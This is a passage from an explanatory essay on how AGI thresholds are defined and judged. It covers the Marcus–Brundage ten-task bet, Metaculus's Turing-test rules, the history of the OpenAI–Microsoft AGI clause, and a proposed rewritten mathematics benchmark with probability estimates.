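| Question | OpenAI's charter | Ten-ability definition |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it? | OpenAI | Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, including Marcus |
| Who gains from a particular verdict? | OpenAI, whose agreement with Microsoft tied money and rights to AGI until April 2026 | No contract is known to depend on it, but some of the authors have staked their reputations on how close AGI is |
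| Who certifies a system? | OpenAI alone until October 2025, and now nobody | Whoever marks the tests, so far mainly the authors |
| Can outsiders check the verdict? | Hardly, without a list of the work and its weights | Partly, though two careful markers may disagree |
| Who can change it? | OpenAI, which has left it alone since at least 2019 | The authors |

Fortune (2026) notes that the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio also co-wrote the ten-ability definition. Having many authors with different views makes it less likely that one person's interest shaped a definition, though they all had to agree to sign it.

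A definition may be right even if its author has a stake in it. Aguilera Briones compares such a definition to a safety standard written by the firm that has to meet it, which people have reason to distrust even when its technical content is good. The same caution applies to declarations of AGI. The Next Web (2026) points out that Huang was replying to Chase Lochmiller, whose company Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre in Texas. Huang, who had sold the chips, was agreeing with him.

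Aguilera Briones applied the procedure to the claim that current systems are AGIs because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on a scale of abilities, a psychological profile or the learning of new skills did not. The claim could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing workers. One critical position produced no verdict because it rejects yes-or-no verdicts altogether.

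Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, scored them and ran the trial alone. Nobody else has checked whether a second person would give the same scores, so there is no evidence yet that the procedure makes judgements of AGI less subjective, though its questions are useful without any scores.

### Ten tasks and a panel of judges

Marcus and Brundage made their bet on 30 December 2024, a few months after Brundage had left OpenAI. If AI systems can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At those odds, a bettor has to be about 91 per cent sure of winning (20,000 ÷ 22,000) to break even. Both men agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. Slightly shortened, the tasks are:

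1. follow a new film, know when to laugh, and answer questions about its plot and characters
2. do the same for a new novel
3. write short biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality without inventing facts
4. learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it
5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases
6. write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a plain description
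7. write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
8. write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
9. make scientific discoveries good enough for a Nobel Prize
10. turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

The terms of the bet between Marcus and Brundage address several of the difficulties that chess raised. Ten completely separate systems can't win it, although developers may adapt a system to a task to some degree. About $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work count as reasonable for each task. People may give little or no help with the books, screenplays and discoveries. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in a strange kitchen, so that the bet would not depend on progress in robotics.

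A system that fails at books, screenplays and discoveries can complete only seven tasks, one short of the pass mark, so Brundage can't win unless AI does something worthy of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel. But he could win with a system that can't follow a film or a novel, though he and Marcus would expect an ordinary adult to follow both. Anyone who judges AGI by what a system still fails to do would reject that result.

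Readers of Marcus and Brundage's post raised other objections. One pointed out that the bet has no rule about repetition, so a single legal brief with no invented cases might count. A system that invents a case in 30 per cent of its briefs has a 70 per cent chance of getting one brief right, but only about a 3 per cent chance of getting ten right in a row. Another reader objected that 10,000 lines can contain hundreds of times as much logic in one programming language as in another. Several complained that hardly any human could write a Pulitzer-winning book, so failing at it proves little.

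A third kind of objection concerned films that deliberately leave a question open. Marcus replied that the judges have broad discretion and that "it is hard to say" might be a great answer. That is a sensible rule, but two panels might apply it differently.

The mathematical task is the only one with a fixed number of trials. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns with Ernest Davis, who had framed the task, it was amended to require success on all 20 of 20 papers from different fields. The papers should rely only on theorems that are already in formal libraries, or that a reader can reach from those libraries with limited extra reading. A system that gets 90 per cent of such proofs right has about a 12 per cent chance of passing, and one that gets 99 per cent right has about an 82 per cent chance. The amendment defines "reliably" with a number, which nobody has done for the legal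 briefs or the programs.

Marcus predicted in 2025 that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. Mathematical results from autumn 2026 have made the tenth task look much easier than the others. The Riemann proof would not clearly count as completing the ninth, because a mathematician guided it and the judges would have to decide whether a theorem is a scientific discovery.

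### A two-hour Turing test

Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, needs rules clear enough for its staff to close a question. Its best-known question on general AI requires a single system that can pass a long Turing test, assemble a model car from instructions, and reach set scores on exam questions and programming problems. Because the system must be unified, a collection of separate programs doesn't qualify.

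A related question requires only a Turing test, and its rules fix most of the faults of the five-minute game. Each conversation must last at least two hours, and both the judges and the human participants must be experts on AI and the ways it fails. The humans try to prove that they are human, while the judges try in earnest to unmask the machine and have the time and knowledge to go beyond small talk.

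To pass, the AI has to persuade at least half of the judges that it is more human than at least 20 per cent of the human participants, which means at least one of the five. If the judges ranked all six participants at random, the AI would come last one time in six, so about 83 per cent of judges would place at least one person below it. The AI needs only 50 per cent, so it could pass even if nearly half of the judges ranked it the least human.

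If only one human takes part, 20 per cent can only mean that person, and a perfect imitation would get about half the judges' votes, which is on the borderline. The organisers therefore change how hard the test is when they choose the number of humans, even though the rule looks precise. The rule also leaves Metaculus's administrators to decide whether a test was well designed and whether anybody cheated.

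### The clause in OpenAI's contract

OpenAI and Microsoft once had far more money at stake on the definition of AGI than anyone who has bet on it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the terms from 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies to Microsoft, whose commercial rights would lapse once OpenAI reached AGI.

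The charter's definition was too loose for such a contract. In December 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had agreed the year before on another definition, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profit its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

Profit is much easier to check than intelligence, though "could generate" still requires a forecast. But profit has little to do with generality. A narrow system might earn $100 billion by designing one very successful medicine, while a general system would earn nothing if its makers gave it away. The programmer Victor Taelin, whose forecast also appears in *2025 in AI predictions*, defined AGI in a similarly checkable way, as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof suggests that a system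 may now meet this definition, but few people would agree that this settles whether it is AGI.

At first OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft feared that it would do so too early, according to Fortune (2025). Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) announced that October, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified one, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or 2030, whichever came first.

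The announcement did not define AGI or name the panel members. A panel like this removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it settles only who decides. Three experts who favoured Chen's definition would have verified AGI at once, and three who favoured Hendrycks's would have refused.

The companies changed the terms again on 27 April 2026, and their announcement (OpenAI, 2026; Microsoft, 2026) doesn't mention AGI. Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. OpenAI pays it a share of revenue until 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded from that phrase that the clause no longer applied, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported the same. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that the panel no longer exists and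 that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce AGI. No ruling by the panel is known.

Two rich companies with strong reasons to write a workable threshold therefore ended up with dates and a spending limit. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt that the label gives anyone the information they need. But a good threshold may still have been possible, because The Decoder traces the renegotiation to OpenAI's wish to sell its products through Amazon, which was unrelated to defining AGI.

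### Rewriting "solves a famous open problem"

In autumn 2026 people who had accepted mathematics as a test still disagreed about which version of a problem counted, how much a mathematician could help and who had the authority to confirm a proof. They could have settled most of this beforehand. The table shows one way to rewrite the threshold, with example numbers, and each row includes what somebody would still have to judge.

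| What to fix | Possible rule | Judgement that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | A committee with no ties to AI companies publishes 50 problems from at least five fields, all at least 20 years old, with a statement of each in Lean | Which problems are famous, and whether the Lean statement captures what mathematicians care about |
| Date | The developer freezes the system on the day the list appears, and the test ends a year later | Whether the training data already contained somebody's unpublished solution |
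| Human help | People supply the statements and one general instruction, the same for every problem, and then nobody intervenes | Whether the instruction contains a mathematical hint |
| Judge | Two independent checkers accept the proof, and three mathematicians named beforehand confirm that the problem was still open | Whether a recent result by somebody else had nearly solved it |
| Cost | At most $1 million of computing for each problem | How to price computing that a company does on its own chips |
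| Repetitions | The system tries every problem once, the organisers publish all the results, and it has to solve at least five, in at least three fields | Whether five is enough |

The repetition rule makes it less likely that a system passes by luck. A system with a 2 per cent chance of solving each problem has about a 64 per cent chance of solving at least one of the 50, but only about a 0.3 per cent chance of solving at least five. A system with a 20 per cent chance on each solves at least five about 98 per cent of the time. These figures assume that success on one problem doesn't affect the chance of solving another, which is roughly why the rule also requires several fields.

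None of the achievements of 2026 would meet this threshold. The Navier–Stokes work cost too much, and people guided both it and the Riemann proof. The October manuscripts come closest. The model behind them may have solved 9 per cent of OpenAI's problems, and if it solved the same share of the committee's, it would have about an even chance of passing. But OpenAI chose the October problems itself, and a committee's list would probably be harder.

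The committee would also have to choose which version of a problem counts before anyone knew which one a machine could solve. For Navier–Stokes, it could specify the version without an external force in the Lean statement, which would settle in advance whether solving the version with one counts.

The rules still require judgements in every row, but most are small enough for a named person to make and explain. The largest judgement is whether passing would show that a system is an AGI. The rewritten threshold fills in all of Majumdar's blanks, but T consists entirely of mathematics. Toby Walsh told Information Age that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test.

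To draw conclusions about AGI, the organisers would have to give the same frozen system a second list of tasks that ordinary adults manage, such as following a new film or learning an unfamiliar game. They would also need to set a minimum score on each task, so that proving theorems could not make up for failing to follow the film. People would argue about what belongs on the list, but they would do so before any results showed which choices would help the machine.
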